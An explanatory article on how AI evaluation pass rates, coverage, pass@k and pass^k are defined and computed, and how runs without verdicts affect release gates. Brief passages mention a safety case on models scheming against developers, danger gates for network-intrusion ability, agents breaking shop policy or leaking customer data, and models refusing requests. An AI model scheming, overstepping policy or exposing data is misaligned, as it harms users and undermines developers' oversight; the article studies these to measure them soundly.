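# Pass rates and release gates in AI evaluation: how they are defined, computed and reported

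## What a pass rate is and how it bears on a release

A pass rate is the share of test runs that an AI system passes. Developers measure it before they release a new system or version to users, and many tie the result to a release gate, a rule they set in advance that permits or blocks a release based on evaluation results. A simple gate might require at least 90% of runs to pass.

Ordinary software has had tests of this sort for decades, and it is usually expected to pass all of them. That standard suits AI systems poorly. Their outputs vary, so the same system can pass a test on one run and fail it on the next, and many jobs, such as replying to an angry customer, have no single right answer. Developers therefore use pass rates, which depend on what they count as a pass and what total they divide by.

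There is no settled way to make or name those choices. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, called for comments on a draft guide. The call, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge" and asked readers which terms needed a standard definition.

### From a task to a decision

A task is one test problem with its instructions, its environment and its scoring rule. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sketches one for a customer-service agent, an AI system that can look things up and take actions as well as talk. A frustrated customer wants a refund. Within ten turns, the agent has to verify the customer's identity, process a refund of no more than 100, send a confirmation and leave the ticket resolved. The scoring rule also checks whether the agent shows some empathy and explains the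 outcome clearly.

A run is one attempt by the system at one task, and a task may get several runs. Anthropic calls a single attempt a "trial", as does *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The guide uses "testing run" for a whole set of evaluations given to a model, so "one run" can mean a single attempt in one document and thousands of attempts in another.

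The harness is the software that gives the system its tasks and tools, runs it and records what happens. (Anthropic also uses "agent harness" for the software that lets a model act as an agent. That software is part of the system under test, and changing it can change the score.) A grader then gives the verdict, which is the pass or fail recorded for the run. The grader can be test code, a person or another AI model. In the refund task, code can check the company's database for the refund, which is better evidence than the agent's message that the money is on its way. Judging the tone of the agent's messages requires a person or a model.

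Some runs end without a verdict, for instance because the environment crashed before there was anything to grade. That is why evaluators need two counts. Planned runs are all the runs they set out to make, whether or not those finished. Scored runs are the ones that ended with a usable verdict. Two ratios follow:

- pass rate = runs passed ÷ runs counted
- coverage = scored runs ÷ planned runs

The denominator of a pass rate is the set of runs it counts. This set is obvious when coverage is 100%, but when coverage is lower, someone has to choose which runs to count, and that choice affects the pass rate even though the system hasn't changed.

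The gate comes next, and the decision is a separate step after it. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte et al., 2026) describes a gate that an Italian consulting firm uses on systems that answer questions from a client's documents. Its four outcomes are promote, manual review, block and not evaluable. The fourth exists because averaging whatever data is available mixes up "measured as bad" with "not measured". Missing evidence can lead to manual review or to "not evaluable", but never to promotion, and a consultant looks at every case that the gate does not promote.

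A gate also rarely depends on one pass rate alone. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) argues for hard blocks, conditions such as a critical safety failure that stop a release whatever the average score, because a rare failure barely lowers the average. An agent that gives one customer's address to another in one run out of 200, and does everything else right, still has a pass rate of 99.5%.

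### Two hundred runs and a 90% gate

This invented example shows why the definitions matter. A company wants to release a customer-service agent. Its evaluators prepare 200 tasks, set the release gate at a pass rate of at least 90%, and then run the agent once on each task. These are the results.

| Result | Runs |
|---|---|
| Passed | 168 |
| Failed | 12 |
| No verdict: the sandbox (the sealed-off test environment) crashed | 9 |
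| No verdict: the run timed out | 6 |
| No verdict: the harness could not read the grader's reply | 5 |
| **Planned runs** | **200** |

Whether the agent passes the gate depends on the denominator, which "at least 90% pass" leaves unspecified. Its 168 passes are 84% of the 200 planned runs, which misses the gate, but 93.3% of the 180 scored runs, which clears it. Coverage is also 90%, but it matches the gate's threshold only by coincidence. The 20 missing verdicts may not belong in one category, because an agent that goes round in circles can cause its own timeout but is hardly to blame for a grader's garbled reply. The company needed a rule for counting runs without verdicts before it started the first run.

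### Comparing systems, catching regressions, deciding on a release

How much this matters depends on what the company wants the number for. The International Network's guide tells evaluators to decide on the purpose first, because the purpose determines everything from the choice of tests to the reporting. Pass rates have three common uses, which depend on the number to very different degrees.

One use of a pass rate is to compare how well different models handle the same tasks. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) ran nine models on 178 requests that scientists had sent to a commercial research agent, and had three AI models grade all 1,602 runs. The graders ranked the nine models in nearly the same order (0.955 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings), but they disagreed about which was best. Two of the graders were also among the nine models. One of these ranked itself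 first, while the other two graders ranked a different model first.

Pass rates are also used to catch regressions, which are losses of quality from one version of a system to the next. The team runs the old and new versions on the same tasks, with the same harness and grader, and looks for a drop. Anthropic recommends keeping a regression suite's pass rate near 100%, so that any decline is a sign that something broke. In an example from Anthropic's online academy, an insurer uses a coding agent whose standing instructions forbid it to log the full content of messages. Someone shortens the instructions and drops that line. The tests run automatically on the change, and the agent logs a customer's name and phone number. One of the five checks fails, which blocks the change because this small release gate has a threshold of 100%.

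Real regressions can be harder to catch. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction that the company added to its coding product in April 2026 to make the model less wordy. It limited text between tool calls to 25 words, and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. The team's evaluations showed no regression over several weeks of internal testing, and the team shipped the change on April 16. After users complained about quality, the team ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop, and removed the instruction on April 20. The original comparison may have been sound for the tasks it included.

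The remaining use is to decide on a release, which requires the score itself to be accurate, as well as the order or the difference. In a comparison, an error that affects both sides equally cancels. If a grader scores both the old version and the new one five points too high, the gap between them is still correct. With a fixed threshold of 90%, however, the same error would pass a version whose correct score is 87%.

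The *K-Bench* results show how large such errors can get. The rubric set 8 out of 10 as the mark for work that a scientist in the field would accept with minor edits. Two models averaged at least 8 on two of the graders' scores, but no model did on the third grader's. If a team had made an average of 8 its release gate, its decision to ship would have depended on which grader it used. The graders also gave each run a yes or no, and they agreed no better on those verdicts. All three accepted 307 runs, exactly two accepted another 335, and only one accepted a further 225. The pass rate for the same 1,602 runs is therefore 19% if a pass needs all three graders, 40% if it needs a majority and 54% if it needs only one.

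The harness and the tasks can change the pass rate just as much. Anthropic reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of published research. A researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" when it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some of the results were impossible to reproduce exactly. The model scored 95% after those faults were fixed and it was given a less restrictive agent harness. A 90% release gate would have blocked the model on its first score but not on its second.

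The same issues arise with other kinds of models. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses ImageNet, the image-recognition test that shaped the field in the 2010s. When researchers rebuilt it from new images using the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. The paper describes a chain of inferences from a score to a decision, each with its own conditions. The score has to hold for new data of the same kind, then for other tests of the same ability, then for the real task. The decision rule must also reflect the value of the outcomes, treat subgroups fairly and avoid harming the wider system.

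For the customer-service agent, "90%" is a good reason to release only if the 200 tasks resemble what customers bring, the grader passes roughly what customers would accept, and someone has grounds for thinking that one failure in ten is tolerable. The first condition is easy to get wrong. In *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent*, Maiorano (2026) tested a working chat agent with both a bank of set questions and simulated users pursuing a goal. Quality scores from the two methods barely correlated (between −0.15 and 0.14), so good answers to the set questions did not indicate whether a user would reach their goal.

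No test result can establish what failure rate is tolerable. Maiorano's gate requires a task success rate of 80%, which is 12 to 15 points below the agent's usual 92% to 95%. That is a sensible way to flag a bad version. But because the threshold is based on the agent's normal performance, it doesn't establish whether users should accept one failure in five.

A denominator that suits one use of a pass rate can be wrong for another. Brueckner and colleagues drew 200 user sessions and kept the 178 that ran to completion under all nine models, because some models had refused some of the requests on safety grounds. This is fair for ranking the models, since each one faces the same tasks. A company deciding whether to release one of the nine would want to include the other 22 sessions, because its users will send similar requests.

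### Caution in opposite directions

The gate in the running example is a quality gate, a release gate that requires a high pass rate on wanted behaviour. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, also use danger gates, which require evidence that a dangerous capability or behaviour is absent, rare or adequately safeguarded. Developers publish such results in the system card, the public report they issue with a model. In the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, for example, Anthropic reported that the model does not cross the threshold that the company's safety framework sets for automating AI research.

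In a test of dangerous capability, passing a task usually means managing to do the dangerous thing, so a low score is reassuring and the cautious choice is to count doubtful runs as passes. Under a quality gate, it is stricter to count them as failures, because that can only lower the pass rate and make the gate harder to clear. The customer-service agent gets 84% that way, and would get 94% if all 20 missing runs counted as passes.

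Now suppose that a developer tests whether a model can break into a computer network unaided, and that its gate allows success in at most 10% of runs. Of 200 runs, 12 succeed, 168 fail and 20 crash. Counting the crashes as failures gives a success rate of 6%, and the model clears the gate. But if the model would have succeeded in all 20 crashed runs, the true rate is 16% and the gate should have blocked it. Counting crashes as failures was strict for the customer-service agent, but it is lenient here because more crashes make the model look safer.

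*FUSE* (2026) measured dangerous capabilities in twelve models, but the models' providers silently filtered some requests, which returned an error instead of an answer. Error rates ranged from 0 to 78.6%. These errors are poor evidence about the model, because a provider can turn the filter off or set it differently for another class of customer, and users may find a way around it. Counting the errors as refusals would give the model credit for its provider's filter.

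A run that finishes and fails is not conclusive either. The model may have had the wrong tools or an unsuitable prompt, and the International Network's guide warns that evaluators can underestimate abilities that a model does not show under default settings. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims against its developers. The argument rested partly on the model's poor results on tests of situational awareness, its grasp of its own circumstances. The reviewers judged these results moderate support for the claim that models do not reliably show the particular behaviours tested, but only weak support for the claim that they lack even basic situational awareness of a kind that would matter in use.

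A test can easily miss a rare harm. If a model does something harmful once in 100,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs will find nothing about 99 times in 100. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves more generally that below a certain rate, no feasible number of clean runs can certify that the harm is absent, so the evidence has to come from something other than a larger test.

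Whether a rule for doubtful runs is strict or lenient depends on which event the verdict counts, not on the subject of the test. Maiorano's chat agent must also reach a safety pass rate of 95%, where a pass is a safe response, so counting doubtful runs as failures is strict. If the same team had counted harmful responses and set a ceiling of 5%, not counting a timed-out run as harmful would have been lenient. One product can easily face both kinds of gate, so a harness that records every timeout as "fail", meaning that the counted event did not occur, will be strict for the first kind and lenient for the second.

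## Deciding what counts as a pass, once and over repeated attempts

Suppose two customer-service agents handle the same refund. One verifies the customer's identity before paying, while the other pays first and verifies afterwards. The company's database looks the same at the end of both conversations, so a grader that checks only the database passes both. Before anyone can compute a pass rate, the company has to decide whether the second agent should pass.

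### Right outcome, wrong process

Checking only the outcome has advantages. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built *τ-bench*, a test in which an AI model plays the customer and the agent under test can read and change the database of a shop or an airline. They wrote each task so that only one final database state is correct. A run passes if the database ends in that state and the agent's messages contain the required facts, such as how much money the customer would save. The conversation can go any way it likes, and code gives the verdict quickly and cheaply. However, Yao and colleagues note that an agent can process a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which breaks the shop's policy, and still pass.

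One way to close the gap is to compare the agent's steps with a reference solution. In *T1-Bench* (2026), a conversation passes only if the agent makes every tool call in the reference, gets every parameter right and reproduces every output. But this rule also fails agents that complete the task in another valid way. For that reason, Anthropic advises against checking for a fixed sequence of tool calls. In one flight-booking test, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and failed the task as written, although its solution was better for the user.

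A more promising approach is to list the few steps that the customer or the law requires, whatever route the agent takes. *CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for 120 customer-service tasks in banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. It turns regulations into 53 "rule cards", each of which links a requirement to the evidence that should appear in the record of a run. For example, a US bank that requires written confirmation of an error reported by phone must tell the customer so during the call and give the address to send it to. Two agents can file identical disputes even if only one gave that notice.

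CXBENCH gives each run separate verdicts on outcome and process. Code checks the order of events and the agent's permissions, an AI judge checks requirements that depend on wording, and a run fails on process if it breaks any requirement. In 840 runs across seven models, 582 reached the right outcome, and 116 of those also followed the required process. The pass rate is therefore 69% if only the outcome counts and 14% if the process must also be correct.

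The ranking of the models also changed. glm-5.1 and deepseek-v4-flash tied at 77.5% on outcome, but glm-5.1 passed both checks in 21.7% of runs and deepseek-v4-flash in 13.3%. With 120 runs per model, much of this could be chance, and only six of the 21 pairwise comparisons were statistically significant.

Of the 466 failed runs, the AI judge alone rejected 329, code alone rejected 38, and both rejected the other 99, so most of the result depends on the judge. An expert who reviewed 120 runs agreed with the judge on 88% of them. Yu and colleagues' precision and recall figures imply that the judge passed 33 of those runs and the expert 27, so the judge does not seem to have been too harsh. But the team had used the same 120 runs to refine the judge, and its experts were software engineers. Yu and colleagues also say that a failed check does not establish a breach of the law.

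The bigger uncertainty is which rules belong on the list. In most of the experiment, the agent drafted a case and the surrounding software submitted it after the customer confirmed. When one model, gpt-5.4, could submit cases itself, it passed both checks in 0.8% of runs. Yu and colleagues then rescored the same conversations without the checks on how the case was submitted, and the pass rate rose to 18.3%. A company should therefore add a process rule to its pass criterion only if it would hold back a release over that rule alone.

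### Passing the tests and being good enough to use

SWE-bench Verified gives coding agents real bug reports from open-source projects, and a run passes if the changed code passes the project's tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, would not have merged roughly half of the passing changes they reviewed, even after an adjustment for noise in their own decisions. The changes came from agents of mid-2024 to late 2025. METR, which evaluates AI systems independently, also points out that the agents, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

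Some newer tests judge a code change by whether a maintainer would merge it. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presented one such benchmark, from the coding company Cognition. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* reports that grading in that version combined tests the agent could not see with a rubric written by maintainers, which covered correct behaviour, regressions, clean builds and style, and the project's conventions. Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. The best score in Anthropic's comparison a month later was 49.1%, for Claude Fable 5.2.

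Models had already passed 80% on SWE-bench Verified. The FrontierCode tasks are different and were chosen to be hard, so the difference between the two scores can't be attributed to the stricter criterion alone. METR's comparison is better evidence of the criterion's effect because the maintainers judged the same changes that had passed the tests.

### Turning a score into a verdict

Many graders give a score, so someone has to choose the cut-off for a pass. Anthropic lists three ways to combine several graders on one task: require their weighted total to reach a threshold, require every grader to give a pass, or use a mixture of the two. With a weighted total, a high score from one grader can make up for a low score from another.

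In *AgentWorld*, Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026) show how a pass rule based on an overall score can hide poor results on one criterion. They ran a customer-support agent through 19 simulated conversations, had AI judges score five criteria, and passed any run with an overall score of at least 0.70. Seventeen of the 19 runs passed. Average scores were above 0.8 for coherence, consistency, relevance and staying in character, but only 0.508 for completeness, which is arguably what a customer cares about most. One run with an anxious simulated customer used all 15 steps and scored 0.42 for completeness, yet it passed with an overall score of 0.761. The two runs that failed scored 0.685 and 0.678 overall, so all 19 would have passed with a cut-off of 0.65.

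Agarwal and colleagues award partial credit, half for the share of steps completed and half for the share of data fields that are correct. An agent that stops after nine of ten steps with four of five fields right scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.85. This score helps a developer see that the agent almost succeeded. But if the missing step was the payment, a cut-off of 0.8 would count the run as a pass even though the customer never got the money.

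A release gate is safer when such steps are compulsory and a cut-off applies only to what remains, such as tone. The cut-off should also mean something outside the scale. In *K-Bench*, for example, 8 out of 10 stood for work that a scientist would accept. Evaluators can check whether a cut-off has its intended meaning by having people review runs that scored just above and just below it.

### At least one pass, or all passes

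When evaluators run a task several times, they can summarise the results with two measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs passes, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k pass. Both equal the ordinary pass rate when k = 1. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

Pass@k comes from research on code generation. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) credit the measure to Kulal and colleagues (2019) and supply the estimator that is now standard. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in the τ-bench paper because a customer-service agent has to work every time.

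Suppose an agent passes a task with probability p. The probability that k independent runs all pass is p^k, and the probability that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Evaluators don't know p, so they estimate these probabilities from n runs of the task, of which c passed.

Write C(n,k) for the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. With ten runs, for example, there are C(10,3) = 120 possible groups of three. A group contains only passes if all its members come from the c passing runs, and there are C(c,k) groups like that. By the same reasoning, C(n−c,k) groups contain only failures. Dividing by the total number of groups gives the two estimates:

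- pass^k = C(c,k) ÷ C(n,k)
- pass@k = 1 − C(n−c,k) ÷ C(n,k)

If there are fewer than k passes, C(c,k) is zero, and so is the estimate of pass^k.

Both estimates are unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions of the whole test they would average out to the true value. Each group consists of k independent runs, so it has probability p^k of containing only passes, and the expected share of such groups is also p^k. This assumes the runs are independent, which they may not be if, say, files from one run are still there in the next. With many tasks, evaluators calculate the estimate for each task first and then average the results.

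Estimating pass^k as (c/n)^k, with the observed pass rate c/n in place of p, gives results that are too high on average. It is equivalent to drawing k runs at random and putting each one back before the next draw, so a single pass can count several times. Suppose an agent passes a task half the time and gets two runs. The true pass^2 is 25%. The estimate (c/n)^2 is 100% if both runs pass, 25% if one does and 0% if neither does, which averages 37.5%. The unbiased formula gives 100% if both pass and 0% otherwise, which averages 25%. For pass@k, substituting c/n for p gives results that are too low on average.

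### Eight passes in ten runs

With ten runs of a task and eight passes, the two methods give these results.

| Measure | Unbiased estimate | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| pass^3 | 56 ÷ 120 = 46.7% | 0.8³ = 51.2% |
| pass^8 | 1 ÷ 45 = 2.2% | 0.8⁸ = 16.8% |
| pass@3 | 100% | 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2% |

The difference is modest at k = 3 but very large at k = 8, where the shortcut gives 16.8% instead of 2.2%. The shortcut can still be exactly right, because if the agent's true pass rate on the task is 80%, its true pass^8 is 16.8%.

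The unbiased estimate also averages 16.8%, but the result of a single test can be far from that. Ten passes in ten runs give an estimate of 100%, nine give 20%, eight give 2.2%, and fewer give 0%. For an agent with a true rate of 80%, those four results have probabilities of about 11%, 27%, 30% and 32%, so nearly three tests in four give an estimate that isn't close to 16.8%. The estimate varies this much because k is nearly as large as n, so the groups overlap heavily and one more failure removes most of those that contained only passes.

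Agarwal and colleagues repeated each of their conversations 16 times and checked whether the agent reached its goal. On a task about refund eligibility, the agent passed 14 or 15 of the 16 runs, depending on the simulated customer's personality, which is a pass rate of 0.88 or 0.94. The estimate of pass^8 was 0.50 with 15 passes and 0.23 with 14, so one extra failure more than halved it.

Making many more runs than k gives a more precise estimate. Chen and colleagues used 200 runs per problem to estimate pass@k for k up to 100. Averaging over many tasks also helps a great deal, so a pass^4 estimate from six runs on each of several hundred tasks can be fairly precise overall, even though the estimate for any one task is nearly useless.

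### Why an overall pass rate is not enough

An overall pass rate is not enough to calculate either measure, because both depend on how the failures are spread across the tasks. The two agents below each pass 70% of runs on a set of two tasks.

| | Chance of passing each task | Overall pass rate | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 70% and 70% | 70% | 97.3% | 34.3% |
| Agent B | 100% and 40% | 70% | 89.2% | 53.2% |

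Agent B has the higher pass^3 because one of its tasks never fails. It also has the lower pass@3, because extra attempts can't improve its result on a task it always passes. For any overall rate, pass^k is lowest when the agent is equally likely to pass every task. It is highest when the agent always passes some tasks and never passes the others, in which case pass^k equals the overall rate. So an agent with a 70% pass rate can have a pass^3 anywhere from 34.3% to 70%.

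Real agents fall between these extremes. In the τ-bench experiments, GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, passed about 61% of runs on the shopping tasks. If it had been equally likely to pass every task, its pass^8 would have been below 2%. The measured pass^8 was about 25%, so there must have been a fair number of tasks that the model passed nearly every time.

*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which researchers at Princeton sent to the US standards agency, compares an agent that always fails the same tasks with one that fails different tasks each time. The two can have the same accuracy, but a developer can fix the first agent's weak spots or keep it away from those tasks, and can do neither for the second. The company with 200 customer-service tasks can't tell which kind of agent it has, because it ran each task only once. Even if its 93.3% were exact, pass^3 could be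 anywhere from 81.3% to 93.3%.

Pass^k is the chance that k customers in a row are satisfied only if all of them bring the same task. People often explain it without that condition, as Agarwal and colleagues do for the 2.2% figure. If each customer brings a task picked at random, the overall pass rate determines the chance, so agents A and B both get through three such customers without a failure 34.3% of the time.

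The figures for agent A match a popular illustration of the gap between pass@3 and pass^3, 97% against 34%. These numbers are calculated as 1 − 0.3³ and 0.7³ for a hypothetical agent with a 70% chance of success on each attempt. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) presents them as a hypothetical example, although it defines pass^k by the shortcut formula. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar, 2026) introduces the same numbers with the words "empirical testing reveals", but describes no test that produced them.

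### What repeated runs have found

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is one of the broadest measurement studies. It tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and ran each task five times. The tasks were 165 from GAIA, which tests general assistants on work that requires web browsing and file handling, and 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. The study excluded the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

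The study has twelve metrics in four groups: whether the agent behaves the same way on repeated runs, whether it copes with rephrased instructions and technical faults, whether it can tell when it is likely to fail, and how much harm its failures do. To test the second group, the team wrote five paraphrases of each instruction and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

The metric closest to pass^k is outcome consistency. For each task, the team takes the pass rate over the five runs, doubles it, subtracts 1 and squares the result. A task that the agent always passes scores 1, four passes out of five score 0.36, and three score 0.04. In the example above, agent A's true rates would give 0.16 and agent B's 0.52. But a task that the agent always fails also scores 1, because the metric ignores accuracy by design. It is therefore useful for diagnosis but unsuitable as a release gate on its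 own. The estimate is also a little high with few runs. An agent that passes at random half the time would average 0.2 over five runs, although its true score is 0.

Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency in all the models. Overall reliability, which they calculate by averaging the first three groups, improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose much more. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of solving a task.

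I would not generalise far from two benchmarks with one agent harness each. Setting the models' randomness to zero where possible may also have made them look more consistent than they are in use. Still, the results are good evidence that accuracy can rise without a similar rise in consistency.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) examines a simpler kind of failure, using 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four, and those within a family differ slightly in wording, layout or detail. The team put every question to 18 models six times and estimated each model's pass^4 on each question. Multiplying the four estimates in a family gives "family pass^4", the chance that all 16 runs (four per question) are correct. These are the results for five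 of the models.

| Model | One run | Four of four, same question | 16 of 16, whole family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Requiring the best models to pass the same question repeatedly lowers their scores very little. GPT-6.2 Astra loses 0.3 points between the first column and the second, so when it fails a question it tends to fail it every time. Most of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass four different questions, and much of that would occur even if failures were independent, since a model with a 97.5% chance of passing each question would pass all four 90.4% of the time. Among the top 12 models, family pass^4 was only 1.9 to 7.8 points higher than it would have been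 if failures within a family were independent. A model that fails one question in a family is therefore only slightly more likely to fail the others, which counts against the idea that each family tests a single skill that a model either has or lacks.

Kelly and colleagues emphasise the gap between family pass^4 and family pass@4, which ranges from 7.6 to 80.1 points across the 18 models. Family pass@4 requires only one correct answer in 16, so it was close to 100% for every model and does little to distinguish them. Relying on it would also have meant missing real improvements. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned more before answering, family pass^4 rose from 63.1% to 80.5%, while family pass@4 hardly changed.

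The team kept only questions that at least one model in a development panel had got wrong, so these figures don't show how often models fail at easy questions in general. The questions also weren't trivial for people. The four human testers answered the original question in each family correctly 90.8% of the time, and all four were right on 86 of the 136.

Requiring 16 passes out of 16 also magnifies small effects. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of runs, and counting these refusals as failures lowered its family pass^4 by 4.4 points.

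### Choosing the measure and k

Pass@k suits work that is easy to check and retry, typically code with a good set of tests. The system writes several versions, the tests show which ones work, and the failed versions do no harm. The check has to exist in the product as well as in the evaluation, because pass@k, as Chen and colleagues describe it, assumes that the best sample is picked using knowledge of the tests. One of their models solved 37.7% of problems with a single sample and 77.5% when the tests were used to choose among 100. It solved 44.5% when the sample with the highest average probability under the model was chosen instead. A product without tests would solve roughly that last share, however high its pass@100.

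Sampling settings also affect pass rates. Chen and colleagues found that the best setting was more random for large k than for k = 1. A developer who reports the best pass@1 and the best pass@100 may therefore be describing two configurations, only one of which users will get.

Pass@k is also the right measure when an attacker may retry. In the invented test of whether a model can break into a network, the success rate is 6%. An attacker who gets ten attempts at each task would succeed on between 6% and 46% of the tasks. The figure is 6% if the model always breaks into some networks and never into the rest, and 46% if every task has the same 6% chance. A danger gate based on single attempts would miss any increase above 6%. If a safe response counts as the pass, the equivalent measure is pass^k, because an attacker with k attempts fails only when all k responses are safe.

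When every attempt must succeed, pass^k is the better measure. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish agents that assist a person, who reviews the output before it takes effect, from agents whose output is final. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be acceptable as an assistant but not on its own. The customer-service agent's output is final. If it refunds the wrong order, a second attempt does not undo the first, so a high pass@k does not help the customer.

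For pass@k, k should match the number of attempts that the product's user or the attacker will get. Choosing k is harder for pass^k, because thousands of customers may bring the same request and there is often no natural number. As k grows, pass^k approaches the share of tasks that the agent never fails. Some teams set gates that require a 100% pass rate on a few critical tasks, but a perfect result over a few runs is weak evidence that the agent never fails. An agent that fails a task one time in ten will still pass five runs out of five 59% of the time.

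## Counting runs that produced no verdict

The formulas for pass rates, pass@k and pass^k all assume that every run ends in a pass or a fail. Twenty of the customer-service agent's 200 runs ended in neither: nine crashed, six timed out and five got unreadable replies from the grader. How to count those 20 depends mainly on what broke. If the agent broke, the run counts as a failure, because a customer would have got no help either. If the testing setup broke, the evaluators don't know whether the agent would have passed.

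### Did the system fail, or the test equipment?

The system is everything the company would release, including the model, its instructions and its tools. The test equipment is whatever exists only for the evaluation, such as the sandbox and the grader. Some parts, such as the connection to the model's provider, can belong to either, depending on what the evaluators want to know.

Epoch AI has handled errors in reaching a model in two ways. To compare companies that host open-weight models, it ran the same models through different hosts on the 198 science questions of GPQA-Diamond. It retried a question up to three times after an error and counted any remaining error as a failure. Hosts that kept rejecting requests because of rate limits scored much lower. This is fair because their customers would get the same rejections. For its public comparison of models, Epoch AI almost always makes sure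 that no errors remain before it reports a score.

These are reasonable defaults for a quality gate.

| How the run ended | What usually failed | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | Equipment, unless the agent caused it | Rerun the task |
| Timeout | System, unless the log shows an outage | Count as a failure |
| Refusal | System | Count as a failure if the agent should have helped |
| Empty or badly formatted answer | System | Count as a failure |
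| Unreadable reply from the grader | Equipment | Grade the saved output again |

Crashes can be hard to attribute. An agent can crash its own sandbox by using too much memory, and if the product will run under the same memory limit, customers will see the same crash.

Similarly, a slow provider can make a good agent time out. Counting timeouts as failures is still the better default, provided that the time limit is close to what customers would tolerate. Excluding them would remove difficult tasks from the pass rate of an agent that is too slow to finish them.

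A refusal is a model response, so it belongs in the denominator, and the task's scoring rule determines whether it was correct. A block by the provider's filter, like the errors in *FUSE*, is poor evidence for a danger gate. For a quality gate, however, the block is part of the system's behavior, because customers will encounter the same filter.

If the grader fails, evaluators can still grade the agent's work again. In *Reliable Evaluation of AI Agents for Investment Research*, Tian, Yu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a low score from a score that evaluators should withhold until they have fixed a fault in the evaluation. They tested three agents on 62 tasks each and found faults in the grading of 48.4% of the 186 runs. The reference information was faulty in 18.8% of runs, and the evidence supplied for grading in 15.1%. The team resolved every fault before accepting the scores, so it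 did not have to drop any runs.

### How Inspect counts them

Inspect is evaluation software from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. Under UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, a scorer, the code that turns a finished run into a verdict, can return a verdict, raise an error, or return a result marked "unscored". Only verdicts count toward the denominator. The policy gives an example with four tasks, each run once.

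| Task | What happened | Value | In the denominator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct answer | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | Incorrect answer | 0 | Yes |
| 3 | Error during scoring | None | No |
| 4 | Unreadable reply from the grader | None | No |

The accuracy is 1/2, although the agent answered only one of the four tasks correctly. Suppose the third run had crashed while the agent was still working. Evaluators can set Inspect to score whatever the agent had done by then. If that partial work counts as incorrect, the run enters the denominator and the accuracy drops to 1/3. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* describes this option as suitable for tests in which a crash is a meaningful result. Scoring partial work can also produce a pass, for example if the agent had already completed the refund.

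Under UK AISI's rule, a run counts as incorrect if the scorer can't find an answer in the required format in the agent's output, but is left unscored and excluded if the scorer can't find one in the grader's output. An empty answer or a detected refusal is labelled "no answer", which by default also counts as zero. This is sensible as long as the scorer looks for the format that the task asked for. Otherwise, a fault in the test counts against the agent.

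By default, when the provider's content filter stops a run, Inspect does not count it as an error and scores whatever the agent produced. Evaluators can set Inspect to treat these refusals as errors, which removes them from the denominator of the pass rate. If the filter stops 10 of 100 runs and the model passes 81 of the other 90, its pass rate is 81% under the default and 90% with the setting on.

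Inspect normally stops an evaluation at the first error, but evaluators can set a tolerance, such as 10% of the tasks. This tolerance doesn't set a minimum for coverage, because Inspect doesn't class every run without a verdict as an error. The customer-service agent's nine sandbox crashes would count for 4.5 percentage points of the 10%, but the five unreadable grader replies wouldn't count toward it.

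### Missing runs that disappear in an average

When each task is run several times, Inspect by default averages each task's runs before calculating the overall pass rate. If a task has one pass and one unscored run, its average is 1.0. The summary then lists one scored task and no unscored ones, and the missing verdict appears only in the record of the individual run.

A summary that counts only unscored tasks can hide many missing verdicts. Suppose evaluators run 100 tasks five times each and the grader fails at random in 20% of runs. About 100 of the 500 verdicts will be missing. But a task counts as unscored only if the grader fails on all five of its runs, which has a probability of 0.03%, so there is a 97% chance that the summary will show no unscored tasks. A task with one pass and four missing verdicts would also carry as much weight as a task with five passes.

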